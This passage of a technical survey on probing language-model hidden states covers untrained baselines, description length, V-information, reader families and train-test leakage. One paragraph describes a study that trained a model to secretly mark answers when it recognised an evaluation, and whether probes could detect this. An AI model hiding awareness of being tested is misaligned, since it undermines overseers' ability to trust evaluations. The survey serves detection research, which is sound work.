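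Zhang and Bowman then cut the labelled data to 1%. The untrained network dropped below every trained one, and also below the baseline of giving each word its most frequent class. They suspected that a random network preserves information about nearby words, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones. Reservoir computing relies on the same effect, leaving a recurrent network random and training only the classifier on top.

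An untrained copy has the same architecture as the real model, so it also shows how much a probe can gain from random nonlinear features. This comparison is needed even when the probe's capacity is limited. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features among a model's raw coordinates without training a classifier. On three randomly initialised models, the search still scored between 0.60 and 0.68, against 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions. The paper attributes the untrained models' excess over 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer), which partly survive random layers.

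The result also depends on which weights are random. Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2's weights, and their MLP probe lost 46 points on parts of speech, while Zhang and Bowman found a gap of only 3 points. The studies also differ in architecture and probe training time, so we can't tell from these figures which difference matters most, but a weak baseline does make the trained model look better.

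In an experiment on linear readout of spatial information, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared a trained model with 100 copies that kept its trained embeddings but had randomised transformer layers. The random layers degraded the spatial information in the embeddings, and a linear probe on the copies' last layer explained about 38% of the variance. The trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the copies at that layer. Part of that advantage must come from preserving information in the embeddings rather than computing anything new, so the comparison should also include a probe on the embeddings themselves.

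The trained model and its random baseline also need the same probe. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), the "frozen" probe trains the token embeddings as well as the output weights, which gives it far more freedom than a linear probe. The baseline therefore trains the same parts with random transformer layers, so the two models differ only in where those layers' weights come from.

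If a probe does clearly better on a trained model than on a well-chosen untrained copy, training made the label easier to read. It may have done so by making a cue easier to read, such as the learned association between a city and its country.

### Description length

Zhang and Bowman's untrained network could be told apart from a trained one because probing it took more labelled data, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks required larger probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two observations into one measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

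Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, then an efficient code lets Alice send that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and about 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, and sending its weights would cost bits too. The online code avoids sending them:

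1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible classes, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these labels with the same settings and random seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels, up to number t₂.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all n labels.

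Let pᵢ be the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and let the S block ends run from t₁ to t_S = n. Adding up the costs gives

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the examples from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Every label after the first block is therefore a test example for a probe that has not yet seen it.

Take 16 yes/no labels in blocks ending at 2, 4, 8 and 16, and compare a real task with a control task. For simplicity, assume that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

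| Labels sent | Real task: p | Real task: bits | Control task: p | Control task: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe | 2.00 | no probe | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 16 bits. The probe does equally well on both tasks on the last block of examples, so a test of the final probe would find no difference between them. The code for the control task is nearly twice as long because the probe needed more examples to perform that well. If each example's label were set by its own coin toss, no probe could bring the expected code length below one bit per label.

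Voita and Titov ran the two-layer MLP on ELMo. At the embedding layer, it was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code was still shorter for the real task, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the control task. One layer up, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. They repeated the comparison at the embedding layer with ten different MLP settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

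They also tried a variational code, whose length does include the description of the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision, which also removes unnecessary units. At the embedding layer, the probe for real parts of speech kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 214 and 137. The two codes broadly agreed, which suggests that the same regularity in the representation lets a probe learn from little data and stay small.

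Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and randomised the layers above. At the first of these layers, a probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, but the online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

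A short code doesn't show that the probe found the concept. If a strong cue always agrees with the label, the probe will learn the cue from very few examples, and the code will be shorter than it would be for the concept alone. The code's length also depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, so it is useful for comparisons but has no natural threshold for success.

### V-information

Description length charges a probe for what it has to learn. V-information instead limits what a reader may compute, and asks how well the best reader within that limit could do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined it relative to a reader family V, such as all linear classifiers. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a reader f gives to label y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average log loss that any reader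 in the family can approach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y | X) ]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the readers see no input. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow readers to ignore their input so that I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing a representation can never increase its mutual information with a label, but it can increase its V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message determines the plain text, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message increases the information that this person can use.

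The earlier XOR example, where the label is positive when two coordinates match, allows an exact calculation. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common and that V is the set of linear readers with a logistic output. Each coordinate averages zero among both the positive and the negative examples, so the gradient of the loss is zero at w = 0 and b = 0. Because the loss is convex, this is its minimum. The best linear reader therefore gives every label a probability of ½, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Once the untrained layer adds its third coordinate, a linear score can have the right sign in all four cases, and scaling up that score brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer is added.

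Xu and colleagues describe this behaviour as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better description, which is that the inequality still holds because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Either way, the definition provides the rigorous account of "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues called for. They remarked that nobody had attempted one, but named Xu and colleagues' work as a possible exception.

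In this calculation, an untrained layer produced the whole bit, so positive V-information doesn't show that the model learned anything, and researchers still need the untrained baseline. Cues also raise V-information. If researchers know the cue, conditional V-information can help. It measures how much a reader family that already has the cue gains from the hidden state.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for reader families of limited complexity, the error of an information estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But their basic estimate fits and scores the readers on the same examples. With an unrestricted linear family and more coordinates than examples, it could therefore reach a full bit of information about coin-toss labels. Scoring the readers on held-out examples avoids this problem.

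### Simple or powerful probes

The definition of V-information does not specify which family of readers to use, and researchers have disagreed about this choice since the early days of probing. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues, who favoured the most powerful probe available, called this a false dichotomy, arguing that the two do not differ in terms of information.

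A more practical argument for powerful probes is that models need not store everything linearly, so a simple probe may miss what is there. Hewitt and Liang themselves found some evidence of this. At finding each word's grammatical parent, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) was 89.0% accurate. The two-layer MLP reached 93.9%, but its selectivity was only 1.9.

The argument for simple probes is that if one can extract a label, later layers may be able to use that label with little further computation. If only a more powerful probe can extract it, the probe may have constructed the label from other information. Hewitt and Liang suspected this of their MLP, which often tagged the last word of phrases such as "Environmental Systems" as a plural proper noun when it was singular. They suggested that the MLP had combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper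 noun", which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues concluded instead that the simpler probe was more likely to mislead, because the MLP made fewer errors overall.

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that favoring powerful probes and favoring simple ones both fail when taken to the extreme. The most powerful probe can only reveal what the sentence already determines. The weakest probes can use little beyond the identity of the word, so they do best on one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate per word and carry no context. A researcher who trusted only the simplest probes would conclude that one-hot vectors encode more about grammar than BERT's vectors do.

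"Pareto Probing" proposes training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the set of such probes forms a frontier. For linear probes, the paper measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To compare the complexity of probes of any type, it shuffles the labels over individual words and measures accuracy on the training set, which shows how much a probe can memorise.

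In part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm. The researchers blamed the task, because a simple dictionary of training words tagged 86% of English test words correctly. So they moved to full dependency parsing, where a probe has to find the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. On that task, the area under the English frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind fastText in Marathi.

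A frontier shows more than a single score, but its shape depends on how complexity is measured, which *Pareto Probing* calls a very open problem. Much of the dispute goes away once researchers say what they want to claim. Someone who needs a working lie detector can use whichever probe is most accurate on new data, but showing that a model has computed whether a statement is true requires a probe too weak to compute it. The argument that learning the task is the same as finding the information holds only for the amount of information, which the prompt already fixes.

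### When the answer takes work to compute

A weak probe's success seems to prove a lot when computing the label takes far more work than the probe can do. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B performs 4,096 multiplications and adds up the results, so if it gives the right answer on new instances of such a problem, the model must have done nearly all of the work. For example, suppose that a prompt contains the product of two large primes, and that a linear probe reliably gives the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. Nobody knows a quick way to get that remainder from the product, so the model would have to be doing something close to factorising.

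The instances must be new because the probe's weights could store the answers to instances from its training. They must also be hard in practice, and choosing a famously hard problem doesn't guarantee that. In the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to decide whether some selection of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The answer is usually yes if the limit is generous, so a probe could do well by reading only the limit. The argument therefore applies only to accuracy beyond what simple guesses like this can achieve.

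An untrained network also performs a great deal of arithmetic, and its random nonlinear features can make any function of a dozen yes/no properties linearly readable. The network would then have done the computation, as the argument claims, but training would have contributed nothing. This explanation quickly becomes implausible as the number of properties grows. Twenty properties have about a million combinations, and by Cover's count, a linear probe on 4,096 fixed features can match almost no function of them on more than about 62% of those combinations. With random features, the probe also still needs examples of nearly every combination. So if a linear probe learns a complicated function from a small share of the possible inputs, and fails to do so on an untrained copy of the model, there is good reason to attribute its success to what the model learned.

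A linear probe could classify equations well at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, but not at layer 12. This is a modest example of the representation's contribution. Linear probes are no more powerful at the later layer, so the layers in between must have made the difference. Testing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of this difference random layers could produce.

Even when an argument of this kind is sound, the probe might still perform the last step of the computation. A thousand coordinates might each carry weak evidence about the answer, which the probe adds up even though the model never does. Most labels that people probe for are also not hard to compute in this sense. For example, a dictionary is enough to get most parts of speech right. The argument is also weaker for more powerful probes, since an attention probe that combines hundreds of hidden states can do much of the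 computation itself.

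## Readers from weakest to strongest

A high AUROC means less when the reader had millions of weights to fit than when it had none. One reader family is at least as strong as another if it contains all of the other's readers. For example, linear readers that use ten coordinates are a subset of all linear readers. An MLP with two hidden units can reproduce any linear reader's score s, because s = max(0, s) − max(0, −s). Some families can't be ranked this way, because neither contains the other. A stronger family can score lower on held-out data, since it may need more examples to find a good reader.

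The table lists the common families of readers. The counts are for d = 4096 and include only the numbers that depend on the labels. Here m₊ and m₋ are the average states of the two classes, pᵢ is the i-th principal component of the states, h′ is a second hidden state, and hₜ is the state at token t.

| Reader | Score | Numbers fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary readout | v·h | 0 |
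| Difference of class means | (m₊ − m₋)·h | 4,096 |
| Ten coordinates | Σ wⱼhⱼ + b, over ten chosen j | 11, plus the choice of coordinates |
| Top ten principal components | Σ wᵢ(pᵢ·h) + b, for i = 1 to 10 | 11 |
| Logistic regression | w·h + b | 4,097 |
| Bilinear, rank 10 | Σ (uᵢ·h)(vᵢ·h′) + b, for i = 1 to 10 | 81,921 |
| Quadratic | hᵀAh + w·h + b | 8,394,753 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | a·max(0, Wh + c) + b | 4,098,001 |
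| Attention, one head | Σ αₜ(w·hₜ) + b, with αₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ) | 8,193 |

### Fixed vocabulary readouts

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The score for "Paris" measures how far that state lies along the row for "Paris". This works only if the earlier layer represents tokens along the same directions as the final layer, which is roughly true in the last few layers but not further back.

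The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of directions between layers. A small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final states at that position and later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this shift to first order. Averaging the Jacobian over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

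J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

The token scores are W_U · norm(J_ℓh), where norm is the model's final normalisation. Ignoring the normalisation, each token's score is v·h, where v is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

J_ℓ has about 16.8 million entries at d = 4096, but none of them depends on a label, so the lens cannot memorise labels. A researcher who tries many tokens and layers and keeps the best combination is still fitting to the labels, though only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and 32 layers, which gives about 4.1 million (2²²) combinations. If these readers behaved independently, at least one would probably match every coin-toss label in a set of 20 examples, but probably not in a set of 40.

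Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Nobody had trained a probe on arithmetic, so the answer must have come from the model. Such a reading shows that the model's state lies along a direction that, on average, makes it more likely to output the word. It doesn't show that the direction affected the output for this prompt.

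The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation for the noise. Let y be the average of the final states at the current and later positions. The least-squares linear map from the hidden state h to y is Cov(y, h)Cov(h)⁻¹, and they show that the averaged Jacobian equals this map if the hidden states are Gaussian. This leaves two sources of error: real states are not Gaussian, and no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are largest in the early layers.

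Fixed readers are useful when a fitted probe could predict the available labels from an easy cue. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. With one system prompt, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe fitted on the sign could therefore do well just by distinguishing the two datasets.

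Donnelly and colleagues instead used ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian-lens scores, and Activation Oracles, which are fine-tuned copies of a model that answer questions about a hidden state. They built all of these on the original model, so none was fitted to the section sign, and none predicted it reliably. Readers fixed in advance can fail simply because their designers chose the wrong words or directions. This model mostly responded to cues of an exam question, which it may represent differently from the general idea of an evaluation.

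### Difference of class means

The simplest way to use labels is to subtract the average state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This method involves no optimisation, so it cannot pick out an unusual direction just because it happens to separate the training set. If the states in both classes vary equally in every direction, this difference also gives the best linear reader.

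The difference of means can miss a label that another linear reader recovers easily. Suppose h = (c + z, z), where the concept c is 1 or −1 and z is unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives it no weight. The resulting score is c + z, which has an AUROC of only about 0.68. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives exactly c and an AUROC of 1.

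When the difference of means succeeds, it is less likely than a larger reader to have relied on memorisation, but just as likely to have relied on a cue such as word choice. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) separated mathematics problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, using 400 prompts with similar length distributions. The difference of means had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out prompts, the same as logistic regression on all 1,024 coordinates, but a classifier using only weighted word counts reached 0.991.

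The difference of means adds up every feature whose average differs between the classes, so one direction can contain length, topic and format at once. Nabi argues that the full probe should have beaten the single direction if the distinction were spread over several directions, but this doesn't follow. The single direction also already had an AUROC of 1.00, which no probe can beat.

The direction may also change when the model is trained further. Nabi repeated the measurement on the same model after reinforcement learning. A refitted reader again reached 1.00, but the old and new mean differences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers. Such a change is a risk for any reader fitted on one version of a model and used on another, as in the section-sign experiment.

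### A few coordinates or components

A reader limited to ten coordinates works well if a few coordinates carry the concept, and badly if the concept is spread across many. Suppose the classes are four standard deviations apart along a direction that weights all 4,096 coordinates equally, and the states vary equally in every direction. The best linear reader then has an AUROC of 0.998, while the best ten-coordinate reader has 0.56. If a ten-coordinate reader succeeds, researchers can alter the specific coordinates it uses to see whether the model's output changes.

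Using the labels to choose the coordinates is a form of fitting that the count of 11 leaves out. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten coordinates from 4,096. Choosing even one can fit noise. With seven positive and seven negative examples, the probability that a meaningless coordinate separates them perfectly is 2/3,432. If the coordinates are independent, we expect two or three of the 4,096 to do so. Researchers therefore have to choose the coordinates using only the training data.

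Principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the labels. But the top components can leave out the concept, as in the earlier example with a strong cue. If a probe can read the concept from the top ten, the concept is one of the larger differences between the states or correlates with one.

### Why a restricted reader needs a random control

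When a restricted reader scores poorly, either the part of the state it reads lacks the concept, or any part of that size would have given a poor score. A probe on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions helps distinguish these explanations.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used this control to study J-space. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all sums of a few Jacobian-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space component of a hidden state is the point in J-space nearest to that state, and it typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

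"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same concepts but assign different roles. Dawlah and colleagues asked whether a linear probe could tell if a given person was performing the action or receiving it. They applied the probe to the full state at the end of the sentence, to a J-space component made from up to 16 vectors, to the remainder of the state, and to a random subspace of matching rank. Accuracy by chance is 0.50:

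| Probe input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder outside J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Much of the drop from 0.989 to 0.587 comes from having so few dimensions, since the random subspace also lost most of the accuracy. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random 16-dimensional subspace keeps on average only 0.3% of the squared length of any given direction. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that J-space leaves out roles. J-space did no better than the random subspace, however. On the two Gemma models it was behind by less than two percentage points, which is too little to show that it is worse.

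The ranks match only approximately. Each sentence has its own set of J-lens vectors, so the J-space components of many sentences can together span more than 16 dimensions. This should have given the J-space probe more freedom than the random one, but it didn't score higher.

The right control depends on how the probe is restricted. A probe limited to the top ten principal components should be compared with one limited to ten random directions. For a probe limited to ten coordinates chosen using the labels, one option is to rotate all the states randomly and then use the labels to choose the best ten coordinates of the rotated states. If the probe does as well on those, there is nothing special about the model's own coordinates.

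### Logistic regression against simpler linear readers

Logistic regression can use any direction in the model's activation space, so with enough training examples it fails only when no weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. If it succeeds, a later part of the model could also obtain the label with one weighted sum.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how much this freedom adds. For each of 17 concepts, such as urgency and sarcasm, the data had 250 pairs of closely matched sentences, in which one sentence expressed the concept and the other was meant not to. Henry compared readers on six models with 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, for a total of 102 combinations of model and concept. Within each combination, all readers used the same layer, the same 400 training sentences and the same 100 test sentences. Pairs were never split between training and test.

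Logistic regression had a held-out AUROC of exactly 1.0 in 67% of combinations, compared with 17% for the difference of means. These percentages exaggerate the typical difference between the two methods. A test set of 50 positive and 50 negative sentences contains 2,500 positive-negative pairs, so one pair in the wrong order lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.9996. The mean AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.965 for the difference of means, and the median gap was only 0.008.

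Most of the gap came from four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. On the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as its average over all concepts, while the difference of means fell behind. So, as in the example with c and z, their labels were linearly decodable, but not along the line between the class averages.

For deception, both readers did worse than usual, at 0.976 and 0.880. Henry suspects that the labels are at fault, and human raters did find a problem with the pairs. They accepted only about 63% of them, because many of the sentences that were supposed to lack deception expressed its opposite. Henry's own reason is that a probe with more weights than training examples should have been able to separate the classes. This argument is weak, because such a probe can fit the training labels whatever they mean, and 400 examples may be too few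 for a harder concept.

Another reader, delta-PCA, subtracts the negative state from the positive state in each matched pair and takes the leading eigenvector of the average of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference. The average of δ is the difference of means. The two directions nearly coincide when the pairs all differ in much the same way, but if the differences vary a lot from pair to pair, the eigenvector can follow that variation instead of the concept. Henry found that delta-PCA's AUROC was on average only 0.007 lower than that of the difference of means at one choice of layer and 0.005 lower at another. Where the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.90, it was 0.139 lower.

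Logistic regression doesn't always outperform the difference of means. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared them on 17 other concepts in three models, mostly using real passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.737 and logistic regression 0.731, across all concepts and 19 ways of combining the tokens. Some of these combinations carry almost no information, which narrows the average gap between any two readers, but logistic regression's extra freedom clearly did not help on average.

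### Readers that multiply

Bilinear readers take two hidden states, such as those of two words that may be grammatically related. The reader computes a weighted sum of each state, multiplies the two sums, and adds up one or more such products. The rank is the number of products, and a low-rank reader misses relations that need more of them. Success shows that the two states together contain the relation, but the reader may have done the comparison itself. For example, it can learn to match cities with countries from their hidden states even if the model never compared them.

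Quadratic readers multiply coordinates of a single state, so they can compute XOR patterns that linear readers cannot. A nonlinear reader's advantage over a linear one can easily mislead, as it did with Othello-GPT. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, then used probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and MLP probes did well, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent.

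Multiplication converts one set of labels into the other. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The piece is black exactly when m·p = 1, which is an XOR pattern. A nonlinear probe can compute this product. So when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, it is worth asking whether the model uses a slightly different concept that is linearly decodable.

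Dawlah and colleagues had a similar concern about roles, because some theories say that a network stores "the doctor is the one acting" as a product of a vector for the doctor and a vector for the role, which a linear probe would miss. They added 2,048 random products of coordinates to the probe's input. Accuracy on J-space at the word for the person was only 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B, and the random subspace again scored higher. A full quadratic reader would have used about 13 million products, so this test could still miss a role that depends on products it left out.

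An MLP with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function of the state, so in principle it misses little, though in practice its training data limits it. If it succeeds, the label can be computed from the state in a step or two, but the MLP rather than the language model may have done that computation, which is why the MLP's selectivity matters.

Agarwal compared a two-layer MLP with logistic regression, using the same five-fold split and the average state over all tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the MLP's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher for frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference. The paper lists legal formality and negation density both in this group and among the concepts where the MLP did worse, which is a contradiction. The MLP also did worse on causation, contrast and hedging. Its deficits ranged from 0.008 to 0.18.

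Agarwal describes the scores on these five concepts as near chance and concludes that the representation is the limiting factor. But the average AUROC for causation was 0.389, and with 700 examples per class, chance alone would rarely move a score more than about 0.03 from 0.5. The low scores may come from how the data were made. For all five concepts, the negative examples were the positive passages rewritten without words such as "because". If a passage is in the training set and its near-identical rewrite is in the test set, a probe tends to give the rewrite the passage's label, which is wrong. A more flexible probe can fit individual passages more closely and so do even worse. Two other concepts with rewritten passages scored above 0.70, so the rewriting cannot fully explain the low scores. Still, they are poor evidence that the models fail to represent causation.

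### Reading many tokens

The readers so far use either a token chosen by hand or an average over all tokens. An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens. It gives each token a weight αₜ that depends on q·hₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and then takes the weighted average of the linear scores w·hₜ. It can therefore find a concept that appears at a different place in each text. With one head, it may still miss relations between tokens because it scores each token separately before averaging.

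When a probe reads many positions, its success shows only that the label can be read from some combination of them. The label may not be in any single hidden state, and the model may never have combined the evidence. At d = 4096, a 400-token passage gives the probe about 1.6 million numbers as input, so it can be far more powerful than logistic regression on one state, even though it has only twice as many weights.

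The gain depends on how the weights are chosen. Agarwal tested fixed weights taken from the model's own attention and got a mean AUROC of 0.770, the same as a plain average over tokens, compared with 0.764 for the last token alone. By contrast, the learned attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 described earlier was 56 points more accurate than a linear probe.

### What the parameter count leaves out

The difference of means and logistic regression fit almost the same number of weights, but they differ in readout capacity. Suppose 4,096 states are pure Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions and have coin-toss labels. Logistic regression can fit all the labels, while the difference of means gets about 84% right. Each state is part of its own class average, which shifts its score toward the correct label by one standard deviation of the noise from the other states. Because that noise is normally distributed,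 it outweighs the shift only about 16% of the time.

A penalty on the weights also reduces capacity without changing their number. Suppose every state has length at most R and the weight vector w has length at most B. Require a score w·h of at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. If such readers can fit every labelling of N states, with labels yᵢ = 1 or −1, then adding up the N requirements gives

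N ≤ w·Σ yᵢhᵢ ≤ B‖Σ yᵢhᵢ‖

For coin-toss labels, the average of ‖Σ yᵢhᵢ‖² is Σ‖hᵢ‖², which is at most NR². At least one labelling must therefore have ‖Σ yᵢhᵢ‖ ≤ R√N. Putting this into the inequality gives N ≤ BR√N, and so

N ≤ B²R²

With states of length 1 and B = 10, a reader can fit every labelling of at most 100 examples with this margin, whether the states have 4,096 dimensions or four million. The bound also depends on the scale of the states. If the states at one layer are twice as long as at another, the same limit on w allows up to four times as many examples. A fair comparison between layers or inputs therefore requires rescaling the states first, using averages and variances from the training set only.

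The best penalty λ differs between readers, so using the same value for all of them can favour one. It is fairer to choose each reader's λ from the same range by cross-validation within the training set. Dawlah and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.0001 to 100. The best accuracy on J-space was 0.645, while accuracy on the random subspace was between 0.678 and 0.724. The random subspace still did better when the penalty was chosen without the test examples, so a badly chosen penalty does not explain the result. Choosing a layer is also a form of tuning. Donnelly and colleagues selected the best layer for each linear probe using labels from the original model, but averaged the Jacobian-lens scores over a fixed range of layers, so ranking the two directly would favour the probes.

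Readers also differ in how many examples they need. Henry estimated the difference of means separately on two halves of the 250 pairs. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in seven models but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, even though logistic regression could read the concepts in that model from half of the pairs. In a companion study, Henry estimated that Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Testing at only one sample size can therefore make a reader that needs more data look like one that cannot express the concept.

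Refitting every reader at several sample sizes helps separate these two cases. A reader that catches up as the data grow had too few examples, while one that stays equally far behind is probably limited by its form. When Henry increased the training data from 10 pairs to 200, delta-PCA stayed just as far behind the difference of means, which suggests that it was converging on a different direction.

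## Held-out prompts, templates and datasets

A reader's score on new examples depends heavily on how new they are. A truth probe fitted on some city statements might face more city statements, the same cities in different words, or statements from an unrelated dataset. Researchers choose between these tests when they choose a split, the rule that decides which examples are for training and which for testing. The main splits, from mildest to most severe, are:

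| What stays out of training | What a good score then rules out | What can still help the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | Recall of single examples | Near-copies, shared people or words, shared wording |
| Everything that shares a prompt or entity with a test item | Recall of facts about that prompt or entity | Wording and layout common to all items |
| The test templates | Dependence on one wording | Cues that come with the data source |
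| The test datasets | Dependence on the quirks of one source | Cues that several sources share |
| One way of producing the behaviour, such as fine-tuning a model to lie | Dependence on how the training examples came about | Anything common to all the ways tested |

A stricter split doesn't automatically include the less strict ones. If a probe is trained on "The city of Paris is in France" and tested on "Paris is a French city", the template is new, but the training data already paired Paris with France. A careful template split therefore also uses different cities for training and testing.

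### Keeping related examples together

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the examples at random into several parts, called folds. They fit a probe on all but one fold, test it on that fold, and repeat this for each fold. Grouped cross-validation puts each group of examples, such as all the questions about one person, in a single fold. Researchers also have to keep the groups together when they use the training data to choose a penalty or a layer.

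He and colleagues sorted vocabulary tokens into categories and found that 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training data, such as the same word with a capital letter. Keeping variants on the same side of the train-test split lowered accuracy at the final checkpoint by about 0.04 in the median category. In one category, accuracy fell to 0.5 at every checkpoint, so the probe had only been matching variants. Accuracy stayed above the chance-level controls in 34 of the 35 categories, although those controls came from the ordinary split, which didn't keep variants together.

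Leakage can also push a score below chance, as it may have done with Agarwal's rewritten passages. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses a dataset with two versions of each question, one where the supplied text conflicts with the model's memory and one where it doesn't. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe is tested on a near-copy of a training example that had the opposite label. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 under a random split and 0.56 when both versions stayed together. The best layer reached about 0.88, so a researcher who chose layers using the leaky split could easily have chosen a bad one.

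Exact copies shared between training and test data are an even worse problem. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which two models were fine-tuned on random, unrelated portions of data. The control should have been uninformative, but the probe's AUROC was close to 1. Some hidden states were bit-for-bit identical, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test folds. Keeping copies in the same fold removed the leak.

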